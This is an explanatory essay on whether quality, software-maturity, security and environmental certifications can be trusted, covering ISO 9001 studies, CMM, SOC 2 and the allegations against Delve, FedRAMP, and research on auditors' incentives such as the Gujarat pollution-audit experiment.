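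The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. Across six ways of choosing comparison firms, the average gain after three years ranged from 2.3 to 9.0 points. Only 147 of the 554 firms had accounts running that long, and because the data end in 1997, those 147 must have been certified by 1994. Firms that sought certification later, perhaps because a customer insisted, may have gained less.

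Most of the clear improvement came in the two years up to certification, before the certificate could have impressed many customers. This suggests that the preparation helped, or that managers were making other improvements at the same time. Corbett and colleagues think both are likely. They suggest that some firms have the capacity to be well managed, and that seeking a certificate prompts them to use it. If so, a firm without that capacity may gain little from certification.

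Results from other countries are less encouraging. Corbett and colleagues cite stock market studies in Brazil and Spain that found no lasting effect from certification. They also cite a study of the Basque region, in which more profitable firms were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable afterwards.

### Growth, survival and jobs

A certificate that only identifies good firms can still be worth having, like education in Spence's model. A reliable factory that nobody has heard of could use one to win orders, even if its products and costs stayed the same.

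*The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) used eleven years of data on American factories. Factories grew faster after certification, and operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, as we would expect if the certificate worked as a signal.

Following the same factories over time controls for lasting differences between them, such as a good location. But a factory may still seek a certificate because it expects to grow, perhaps after hiring an ambitious manager. It is hard to see why such plans would matter more in markets where buyers know little, so the larger effect there makes selection a less convincing explanation.

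Corbett and colleagues, by contrast, found only weak effects on sales and attributed most of the gain to lower costs. The two results may be compatible, because publicly traded companies are already visible to customers, whereas a small factory has more to gain from an outside body's certification. This explanation fits an earlier American study of share prices, cited by Corbett and colleagues, in which investors reacted favourably when small firms announced their first certificate but not when larger ones did.

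*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examines outcomes for employees as well as owners. It compares California companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with a matched group that had not, nearly 1,000 companies in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment, total payroll and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

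These are good results for the standard. Average pay rose, even though writing down every procedure could make work duller and easier to hand to lower-paid staff. But growing companies may have raised the average partly by hiring more skilled people, so existing employees did not necessarily earn more.

The difference in survival is harder to interpret. An owner who expects to close next year has no reason to begin a process that takes up to 18 months. Matching can only balance what researchers can observe, and company records rarely show owners' expectations. But if certification kept some weak firms alive, those firms would have lowered the average growth of surviving adopters, so Levine and Toffel's comparison of survivors could understate the benefit.

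### Certificates without the work

Some companies keep the documents that a standard requires without changing their daily work, which organisation researchers call decoupling. At the X-ray supplier, an engineer might fix a fault after a phone call from the hospital and fill in the complaint form the week before the audit. The form would satisfy the auditor, but nobody would have used it to find out why the fault occurred.

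Much of the research on decoupling concerns ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001. *Corporate greening through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified Canadian organisations and found that adoption tended to produce ceremonial behaviour, meant to make them appear to conform. The study shows how daily work in a certified organisation can depart from the standard. It had no uncertified comparison group, so it can't show how much performance changed, and nine organisations are too few to show how common the problem is.

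Aravind and Christmann (2011) grouped facilities certified to ISO 14001 by how well they had implemented the standard, then compared their environmental performance with that of uncertified facilities. Certified facilities as a whole did not perform significantly better, but those with high-quality implementation did. According to Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary of the study, certified facilities that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems performed no differently from uncertified ones.

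This is the clearest evidence that a certificate can cover both facilities that implement a standard thoroughly and facilities that don't. But it doesn't fully solve the selection problem, because managers who implement a standard thoroughly may have run cleaner facilities anyway. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how each facility performed before it began implementing the standard.

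Differences in implementation may also explain why earlier studies of ISO 14001 disagree, as Yin and Schmeidler (2009) suggest. Suppose a facility that changes its work pollutes 20% less, and one that only writes documents pollutes as much as before. If half the certified facilities in a region change their work, certified facilities will pollute 10% less on average. If only one in ten does, they will pollute 2% less, a difference that a study could easily miss. A buyer could not learn from either average whether a particular facility had changed its work.

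Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply with the standard depending on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what penalties they expected, and their own capabilities. A customer that only asks whether a supplier has a certificate therefore gives the supplier little reason to do more than pass the audit.

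Some decoupling has causes inside the company. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises*, which drew on 65 interviews with managers and employees at eight Spanish firms, concluded that such enterprises tend to adopt the standard symbolically because of internal circumstances, rather than external demands as is usually thought. A stricter customer might therefore change what one supplier does but have little effect on another whose managers lack the time or interest.

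### Maturity ratings in software

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense was buying large amounts of software that arrived late, cost more than planned and contained serious faults. Before signing a contract, it wanted to know which contractors could deliver. In response, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which the department funded, developed the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) to grade contractors rather than just pass or fail them.

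The model rates an organisation's way of producing software on five levels:

1. *Initial.* Success depends mostly on the efforts of individuals.
2. *Repeatable.* Projects plan and track their work well enough to repeat earlier successes.
3. *Defined.* The whole organisation has a common, documented process, which each project adapts.
4. *Managed.* The organisation measures its process and the quality of its products, and uses the figures to control them.
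5. *Optimizing.* It uses those measurements to keep improving the process.

A buyer can learn more from such a scale than from a single threshold if the ratings are accurate and badly run contractors find it harder to reach the higher levels.

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from one large technology firm. Products developed with a more mature process had fewer defects. The additional planning, reviews and measurement took effort, but the higher quality saved more, and the products also took less time to develop. If, say, reviews took 100 hours and caught 30 faults that would each have taken five hours to repair later, the team would save 50 hours overall.

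Because all 30 products came from the same firm, differences between companies can't explain the result. But if the more mature projects came later, better tools and more experienced programmers may also have helped. And a firm that lets researchers examine its records for 30 products probably takes measurement more seriously than most, so its results may not apply to a contractor that wants a rating only to win a bid.

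There is evidence that companies with high CMM ratings did not always produce good software. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an article in *CIO* magazine, describes how Reasoning, a company that checked code automatically, inspected 89 programs. On average, programs from companies that claimed a CMM rating had about as many defects as programs from other companies. Programs from companies claiming level 5, the highest rating, had the most defects of any group. But when Reasoning sent the programs back for repair and tested them again, only the code from companies claiming a rating had improved.

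The second test supports the model, because a mature process should make faults easier to find and correct. The first is a warning to buyers, though the companies reported their own ratings and may have exaggerated them. The programs may also have differed in difficulty.

Even an honest rating could mislead a buyer, because assessors examined a selection of an organisation's projects. The contractor, like a consultancy with certified engineers, could give the next job to other people who worked in their own way. A buyer would have to check how the assigned team works as well as its employer's rating.

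### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A standard can change how people work, identify firms that were already better, or merely produce documents. All three can happen in the same market, and even in different departments of one company, but each leaves different evidence.

| What certification does | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Changes work | Defects and costs fall during preparation, compared with firms on the same earlier path, even if customers don't know about the certificate |
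| Identifies better firms | The firms were better before they applied. Their quality doesn't change, but their sales may grow once buyers see the certificate |
| Produces documents | Certified firms are no better than others before or after, and what staff do differs from what the records describe |

Corbett and colleagues found that certified firms' costs fell, which is consistent with certification changing how firms work. Terlaak and King found faster growth among little-known factories, which is consistent with certification acting as a signal to buyers. In both studies, the firms chose for themselves whether to become certified. A randomised trial could avoid this self-selection, and the Mexican consulting experiment shows that such a trial is feasible.

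Researchers could randomly divide a few hundred small firms that want ISO 9001 certification into three groups. The first would get help putting the standard into practice, then an audit and a certificate. The second would get the same help but no certificate until the trial ended. The third would wait. Comparing defects in the second and third groups would measure how putting the standard into practice affects the firms' work. Any extra sales in the first group compared with the second would measure the certificate's value as a signal to buyers, although the prospect of an audit might also make people work more carefully.

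The researchers would need to measure defects themselves, because a company that keeps better records may appear to have more faults just because it has started counting them. They would also need to visit unannounced. At the X-ray supplier, they could pick an old complaint from the hospital's files and ask the engineer who handled it what happened next.

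## How far can a cloud provider's security report be trusted?

A hospital can learn from experience how its X-ray supplier handles complaints, but it can't see how the supplier protects patients' scans, which sit on rented servers in a data centre that neither of them owns. So it asks for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on the supplier's claims about its security. Such a report can be good evidence that a company followed particular security procedures during particular months, as long as the accountant really tested them. The buyer usually can't tell from the report whether the accountant did.

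### Why customers ask for the reports

When hospitals kept their records on their own computers, their staff could inspect the security. A cloud supplier with 500 customers can't let 500 teams of inspectors into its systems. Since 1992, American accountants had dealt with this problem at payroll processors and similar firms by examining them under a standard called SAS 70, so that each client's auditor did not have to repeat the work. Technology companies began showing SAS 70 reports to customers as proof of security, although the standard dealt with controls over financial reporting. In 2011, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) replaced these reports with a new set, including SOC 2 for security and related matters.

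Buyers outside the United States more often ask for ISO 27001, a management-system standard for information security. Certification follows the same three-year cycle as ISO 9001, and the certificate is a page or two long. A SOC 2 report can run to a hundred pages and may list each test and its result, so a careful reader can learn much more from it.

A SOC 2 report can save a supplier a lot of work. Suppose 200 customers each send the supplier a yearly security questionnaire that takes six hours to answer. The supplier spends 1,200 hours a year on them, and the customers learn only what it claims about itself. If most of them accept a SOC 2 report instead, the supplier saves most of those hours, and the customers get claims that an accountant has checked.

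Many young companies now need a SOC 2 report before customers will buy from them. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes purchasing departments that demand the report and sales teams that race to get it. *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, by the accounting firm Boulay, also mentions growing pressure from business partners. In June 2026 Scytale, which sells compliance software, advertised on billboards and an LED truck during New York Tech Week. According to *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* (Constantin, 2026), the message was that your prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and you didn't have it. Scytale profits from that worry, but losing a contract for lack of a report is a real problem for a start-up.

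### What the accountant examines

A SOC 2 examination has five main steps.

1. *Choosing the scope.* The company decides which service the report will cover. The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory.
2. *Describing the system.* The company describes its service, its technology and its controls, meaning the measures it uses to meet the criteria. A criterion sets an aim, such as keeping unauthorised people out. The company chooses how to achieve it.
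3. *Making the claim.* Managers sign a statement that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria.
4. *Testing.* The accountant designs tests, collects evidence and decides whether the controls are adequate.
5. *Reporting.* The accountant signs an opinion. The report also contains the managers' statement and the description of the system.

Suppose the X-ray supplier promises that when someone leaves, it will close their account within one working day. For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether this and the other controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three months to a year. The accountant might take 25 people who left during that period and compare the date each person left with the date their account was closed. A Type II report lists these tests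 and their results.

The chance of finding late closures depends heavily on the size of the sample. If the supplier closed 10% of accounts late, the chance that a sample of 25 would include none of them is 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 7%. With a sample of five, it would be 59%. The accountant can list a few late closures as exceptions and still give a favourable opinion overall, so a hospital that reads only the opinion will miss them.

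The hospital also has to check what the report covers. It may exclude the company that owns the data centre, which has its own report. Its conclusions may also depend on the hospital doing certain things itself, such as telling the supplier when a radiologist leaves. And, as with ISO 9001, a favourable opinion doesn't mean that the supplier set itself strict rules. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), stresses that a Type II report was never meant to guarantee security.

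The accountant must be independent of the company. A consultant or software firm may help the company write its description and choose its controls, but the tests and conclusions have to be the accountant's own work.

### What compliance software automates

Companies used to spend months preparing spreadsheets and screenshots for an examination. Compliance software now connects to a company's systems and collects much of the evidence directly. It can check whether the database is encrypted and whether every employee needs a second proof of identity to log in. It also supplies draft policies, reminds staff to finish their security training and gives the accountant one place to find everything. Many products publish a "trust page" that lists the company's security measures for customers.

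These savings need not make an examination worse. Software can check every account every day, whereas an accountant might have looked at 25 once a year. But it can't easily judge whether a control suits the company, or whether staff follow a policy that they accepted with one click. Software can cut the preparation and paperwork to a few days, but a company starting from scratch can't get a Type II report that fast, because the accountant has to examine how the controls worked over months.

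Software companies also introduce customers to auditors. An audit firm that gets most of its work this way has to please the software company as well as the client that pays it. If the firm fails too many of the software company's customers, the company may stop sending it new ones.

### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, two dropouts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Delve in 2023. The company promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days. Delve was accepted by the start-up programme Y Combinator, and in 2025 it raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million.

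In March 2026 an anonymous writer from a company that had used Delve published a long attack on it, with help from other customers. In *Delve*, signed DeepDelver (2026), the writer alleged that Delve invented evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and that audit firms then signed the reports without proper checks.

Delve first quoted the writer's company $15,000 for SOC 2, then $13,000. When the company seemed likely to choose a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if Delve had spent the whole fee on that test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company got only an automated scan. The company's staff could also accept three pre-written security incidents, ten standard risks and ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place.

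The main evidence comes from a leak. In late December 2025 someone emailed several hundred Delve customers, saying that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that it linked to draft reports, and that their final reports were valid.

DeepDelver found 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files. A sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, as did a garbled sentence about "cloud architecture including database". DeepDelver and many other accounts of the affair call 493 of the reports nearly identical, and DeepDelver says that only a signature, a short company description and two diagrams differed between customers. A search for a few sentences can't establish this, because reports built on the same template could still differ where it matters.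 Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* reports that DeepDelver also claims 321 of 322 public Delve trust pages listed identical controls. That similarity isn't damning, because small software companies that rent the same servers may need much the same measures, though Delve had advertised programmes made to fit each client.

The auditors' conclusions are much harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and according to DeepDelver, in every one the auditor wrote that it could not test certain controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. Supposedly, none of these companies had a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer in three months. The conclusion about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

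Suppose each company had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months. If these outcomes were independent, the chance that all 259 companies did so would be 0.9<sup>259</sup>, or about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the combined chance would be about 7%. Separate tests of 259 companies are very unlikely to have produced these conclusions. According to DeepDelver, some of the drafts also contained test results and a final opinion before the customer had filled in its description.

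One possible innocent explanation is that Delve put sample conclusions into its drafts and the auditors replaced them after doing their own tests. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would show whether they did. DeepDelver alleges that several audit firms signed the template unchanged, and that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers used just two firms. According to IANS, Delve replied that customers could choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network were widely used.

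The anonymous author, DeepDelver, has an obvious interest in blaming Delve. By the author's own account, DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave customers false answers about the company's security. But these are embarrassing things to admit, and DeepDelver published the leaked files so that others could check the counts.

### Delve's reply and what followed

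Delve denied the allegations. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* quotes the company as saying, "Final reports and opinions are issued solely by independent, licensed auditors, not Delve." Delve said the allegedly invented evidence was standard templates. In a video on 3 April 2026, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context.

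Delve is right about who issues SOC 2 reports, but that doesn't answer the allegation that Delve wrote the conclusions before the auditors signed them. If the allegation is true, the auditors are also at fault, because they were required to reach their own conclusions.

Y Combinator soon removed Delve from its directory, and Kocalar said the two had "parted ways". Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Insight Partners, Delve's main investor, deleted posts about its investment and then restored the main one. Customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to rival products, Inc. reported. According to WeMoral, the founders promised free repeat audits and a new network of auditors.

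Delve also became a defendant in a lawsuit about a data breach at Mercor, which was not its customer. Mercor hires experts to produce training data for AI developers. It used LiteLLM, a free software library whose maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. Attackers stole the credentials that LiteLLM's maker used to publish its software and released two versions that could steal passwords and keys. These versions were available for about 40 minutes in March 2026. Mercor confirmed a major breach, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

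According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Delve, Mercor and LiteLLM's maker in a class action in a Texas federal court, in a complaint dated 5 April. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports and that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates. After the breach, LiteLLM left Delve for Vanta, a competitor. The plaintiffs treat the switch as an implicit admission that the certificates were inadequate, but it is weak evidence of that, because any company in LiteLLM's position would want to distance itself from Delve.

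The plaintiffs may also struggle to link the certificates to the theft. They would have to persuade a court that Mercor would have acted differently without the certificates, or that a proper examination would have stopped the attackers. An honest accountant might have tested how LiteLLM protected its publishing credentials, but might just as easily have tested something else or missed the weakness.

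WeMoral reports that a second suit against Delve was filed in California on 21 April. The law firm Hausfeld filed a case against Mercor there the same day, but its summary of that case, *Mercor Data Breach*, doesn't mention Delve. In late May Chio still described the allegations as unproven, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them since. Chio runs Coverbase, which sells software for checking suppliers and stands to gain if buyers trust SOC 2 reports less, so his caution carries some weight.

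Investors are still funding automated compliance. Comp AI, one of Delve's rivals, raised $34 million in September 2026 and is expanding into continuous security monitoring (Dina, 2026, *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance*). Continuous monitoring addresses one weakness of a SOC 2 report, which is out of date by the time anyone reads it, but someone independent still has to check that the monitoring works.

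### How accountants check one another

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, in which another accountant examines a sample of the firm's work, normally every three years. The AICPA was worried about fast, cheap examinations before DeepDelver's post appeared. In February 2026 its magazine published a warning about promises of "fast and easy" reports, and in May the AICPA issued new guidance to reviewers.

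Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the guidance without naming Delve. Reviewers should find out which outside software a firm uses, what relationship it has with the seller, and whether the firm finishes its work implausibly fast. If something looks wrong, they may take several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not design its work around each client. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, said that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms".

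Reviewing several of a firm's files is clearly better than reviewing one. If a fifth of the firm's examinations are unsound, a reviewer who opens one file at random has a 20% chance of finding an unsound one, while a reviewer who opens five has about a 67% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer with several files can also compare them for copying, which can't be detected from a single file even if the firm has copied every report it signed.

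A reviewer who finds that a firm did not follow professional standards on an engagement will probably call that engagement "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished work. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that issue SOC 2 reports in June 2026. In some cases a subject expert checks the reviewer's conclusions. The AICPA says this practice has improved the performance of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s.

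Peer review can still miss a lot. The reviewer reads the accountant's files but doesn't retest the client's systems. If AI software wrote a differently worded risk assessment for each client, the files could look distinct even if nobody had done the work. Buyers may also rely on a bad report for two years before a reviewer sees it. And the firm under review chooses and pays its reviewer, just as the client pays the accountant.

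A large customer can check some things itself. IANS advises companies to ask their software supplier what the auditor sees and at what stage, and to confirm that the auditor designed the tests. It also recommends picking five to ten controls at random and checking the evidence behind them. The hospital could ask its X-ray supplier to show this evidence on a video call, starting with the accounts of the last few people who left.

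According to DeepDelver, quite a few large companies never opened the report and ticked a box. Others sent questionnaires, then asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company could not answer honestly and lost several contracts. The SOC 2 report had therefore not replaced all the questionnaires, and those that remained exposed problems that the auditor had apparently let through.

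### When the government reads the file

In 2011 the American government created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to assess the security of cloud services that its agencies use. The government sets the controls, whereas SOC 2 lets suppliers choose their own. A system that holds moderately sensitive data needs more than 300 controls. Once one agency has authorised a service, others can reuse the evidence.

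Under FedRAMP, the cloud company hires and pays an accredited assessor to test its controls, as it does under SOC 2. But government staff, whom the supplier doesn't pay, then read the assessor's work. With this extra check, authorisation has often taken more than a year, which favours large companies that can wait. In 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents.

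Government reviewers can also approve a service they have not fully examined. In March 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described how FedRAMP approved Government Community Cloud High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft in 2020 for detailed diagrams of how it encrypted data, and over the following years received only part of what they wanted. Agencies could use the service in the meantime, and it spread through the government. In late 2024 the reviewers were still not confident they could assess its security, but FedRAMP authorised it, largely because so many agencies already depended on it.

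ProPublica also reported that assessors paid by Microsoft had recommended the service while telling FedRAMP privately that they could not get a full picture of it. Microsoft defended its security. The missing diagrams don't show that the service was unsafe, and Microsoft may well protect data better than most of the agencies could themselves. But a small supplier that failed to produce the same documents would have had little chance of approval, because no agency would have needed its product yet.

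### Do companies with reports have fewer breaches?

An examination can improve security by making a small company do things it has been putting off. Even DeepDelver's account has some evidence of this, since each employee spent about two hours on tasks that included security training, a background check and securing a laptop. Few start-ups would have done all that in the same month without a customer asking for a report. But the examination was not strict enough. Delve approved the company under the American health-privacy law even though a few of the laptops could not encrypt their disks.

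Nobody seems to have published a convincing comparison of breach rates at companies with and without SOC 2 reports. Such a comparison would be hard to make, because companies that need a report tend to hold more valuable data, so attackers try harder, and because companies with better monitoring discover breaches that others miss. Suppose two groups of companies each suffer 50 breaches. If the first group detects 80% of them and the second 40%, the first will publish a figure of 40 and the second 20, and the group with better monitoring will appear less secure.

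Research on American healthcare organisations gives some indirect evidence. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested only after one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. If the same is true of cloud suppliers, a company that improves its security because a customer demands a SOC 2 report will benefit, but less than one that does so voluntarily.

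The most favourable figure is for Cyber Essentials, a simpler certificate backed by the British government. It covers five basic technical measures, including firewalls, security updates and malware protection. The government says organisations with these measures in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference is probably a selection effect. Insurers could find out how much by comparing the same organisations' claims before and after they were first certified, and could do the same for SOC 2.

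## Do certifiers report honestly on the clients who pay them?

Certifiers often don't report honestly on the clients who pay them if nobody rechecks their work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, and those auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. When researchers chose and paid the auditors instead, and had some measurements repeated, the figure fell to about 5%.

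ISO 9001 auditors and the accountants who sign SOC 2 reports are also paid by the clients they assess. The accusations against Delve's auditors are unproven, but auditors paid this way have a clear financial incentive to report favorably.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a certifier finds that a client should fail its audit. If the certifier passes the client anyway, it keeps fees worth £10,000 a year for ten years, or £100,000 in total. If it fails the client, the client leaves. Exposure of the false pass would cost the certifier £500,000. Ignoring discounting (the lower value of money that arrives later), leniency pays if the chance of exposure, *p*, satisfies

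*p* × £500,000 < £100,000,

which means any chance below 20%. Many certifiers would refuse on principle, so this measures the temptation and not how many give in to it. Each row of the table below changes one thing in the original case.

| Change | Gain from leniency | Cost of exposure | Leniency pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | £500,000 | 20% |
| Reputation: other clients worth £500,000 also leave after exposure | £100,000 | £1,000,000 | 10% |
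| Liability: buyers can claim £300,000 in compensation | £100,000 | £800,000 | 12.5% |
| Rotation: the client must change certifier after three years | £30,000 | £500,000 | 6% |

Spot checks raise the chance of exposure without changing the 20% threshold. If a regulator has a 5% chance of rechecking the client each year, and a recheck always reveals a false pass, the chance of exposure over ten years is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Leniency would then gain the certifier £100,000 but cost it about £200,000 on average. Without rechecks, the chance of exposure might be only 2%, and leniency would pay in every row of the table.

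A certifier also can't lose more than it owns, however much a court awards. Suppose a small certifier has £60,000 and would earn £100,000 by being lenient. Leniency would be profitable even if the certifier were certain to be exposed.

### Honest certificates that reveal little

A certifier can also withhold information from buyers without lying. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a certifier that can discover the quality of sellers' goods and decide how much to reveal. Under Lizzeri's assumptions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

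For example, suppose three sellers have goods worth £100, £200 and £300 to buyers, who assume that any uncertified good is worth £100. If the certifier reveals each good's exact value, a certificate is worth nothing to the first seller, £100 to the second and £200 to the third. If it charges everyone the same fee, the certifier can then earn at most £200, by selling two certificates at £100 or one at £200. If it instead gives all three goods the same pass, buyers learn nothing about which good is which and will pay the average value, £200, for any of them. Each seller then gains £100 from the certificate, so the certifier can earn £300.

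After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers proposed that credit rating agencies charge flat fees in advance, so that an agency would earn no more for a good rating than for a bad one. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier limited to flat fees can still make the same maximum profit by revealing less. In the example, a certifier that could charge £0, £100 and £200 would earn £300 while revealing everything, but a flat fee makes the uninformative pass more profitable.

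In Pollrich and Strausz's model, the vagueness does no economic harm, because every good that should be sold still is. But the model takes quality as fixed. A real supplier could improve its product, but has less reason to if buyers can't see differences in quality above the pass mark.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were fairly strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

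Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) concluded that auditors were often skipping measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

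1. *Random assignment.* The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. *Central payment at a fixed fee.* Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. *Repeat measurements.* Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
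4. *A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only.* The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particles in smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because a very low one might look suspicious.

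Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings. Under the new rules, the figure was 23 percentage points lower. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported violations more often at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

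The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off a plant's power when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits helped because the regulator was prepared to act on them, and plants that expected no penalty had little reason to clean up.

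Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

### Which of the changes worked?

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, though anyone who wants to pay AI auditors differently would like to know. Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so comparing the groups measures only the combined effect. Testing every combination would have split the plants into up to 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small are unlikely to give reliable results.

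The changes may also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central fund would not stop them from picking a lenient one. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Random assignment would do little good if the fee were too low to pay for the laboratory tests.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then rose sharply when the bonus began, while reported pollution at the other plants hardly changed. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the rise.

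The old rules already required rotation by making auditors leave a plant after three years. This should have reduced the value of pleasing the plant, but auditors still misreported more than a quarter of readings. As in the £10,000 example, even a smaller gain from leniency is enough to make misreporting worthwhile if almost nobody gets caught.

### Which auditors find more violations?

Evidence from outside Gujarat also suggests that payment matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. In these audits, one of the world's largest supply-chain auditors had checked whether the suppliers followed their customers' codes of conduct on matters such as safety and child labour.

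Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no repeat inspections to show how many violations each factory really had. A returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory fixed those found on the last visit. A supplier that pays for its own audit may have less to hide. But a returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or look only for the kinds of problems found last time.

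Other studies also suggest that certifiers' financial interests affect their reports. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Research cited by Short and colleagues found that auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or had a chance to sell the client other services.

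That finding about competition can be reconciled with Lizzeri's result that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. The certifiers in his model can withhold information but not falsify it. If they can also lie, and their clients choose among them, a certifier can compete by being lenient.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

A lenient certifier may also attract the wrong applicants. TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a seal to reassure visitors about privacy. A website that planned to spam its visitors might value the seal more than a famous shop would, since people already trusted the shop. If TRUSTe's checks were easy to pass, the least trustworthy sites could be the most eager to buy the seal, a problem known as adverse selection.

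*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on about half a million popular websites. Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that websites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

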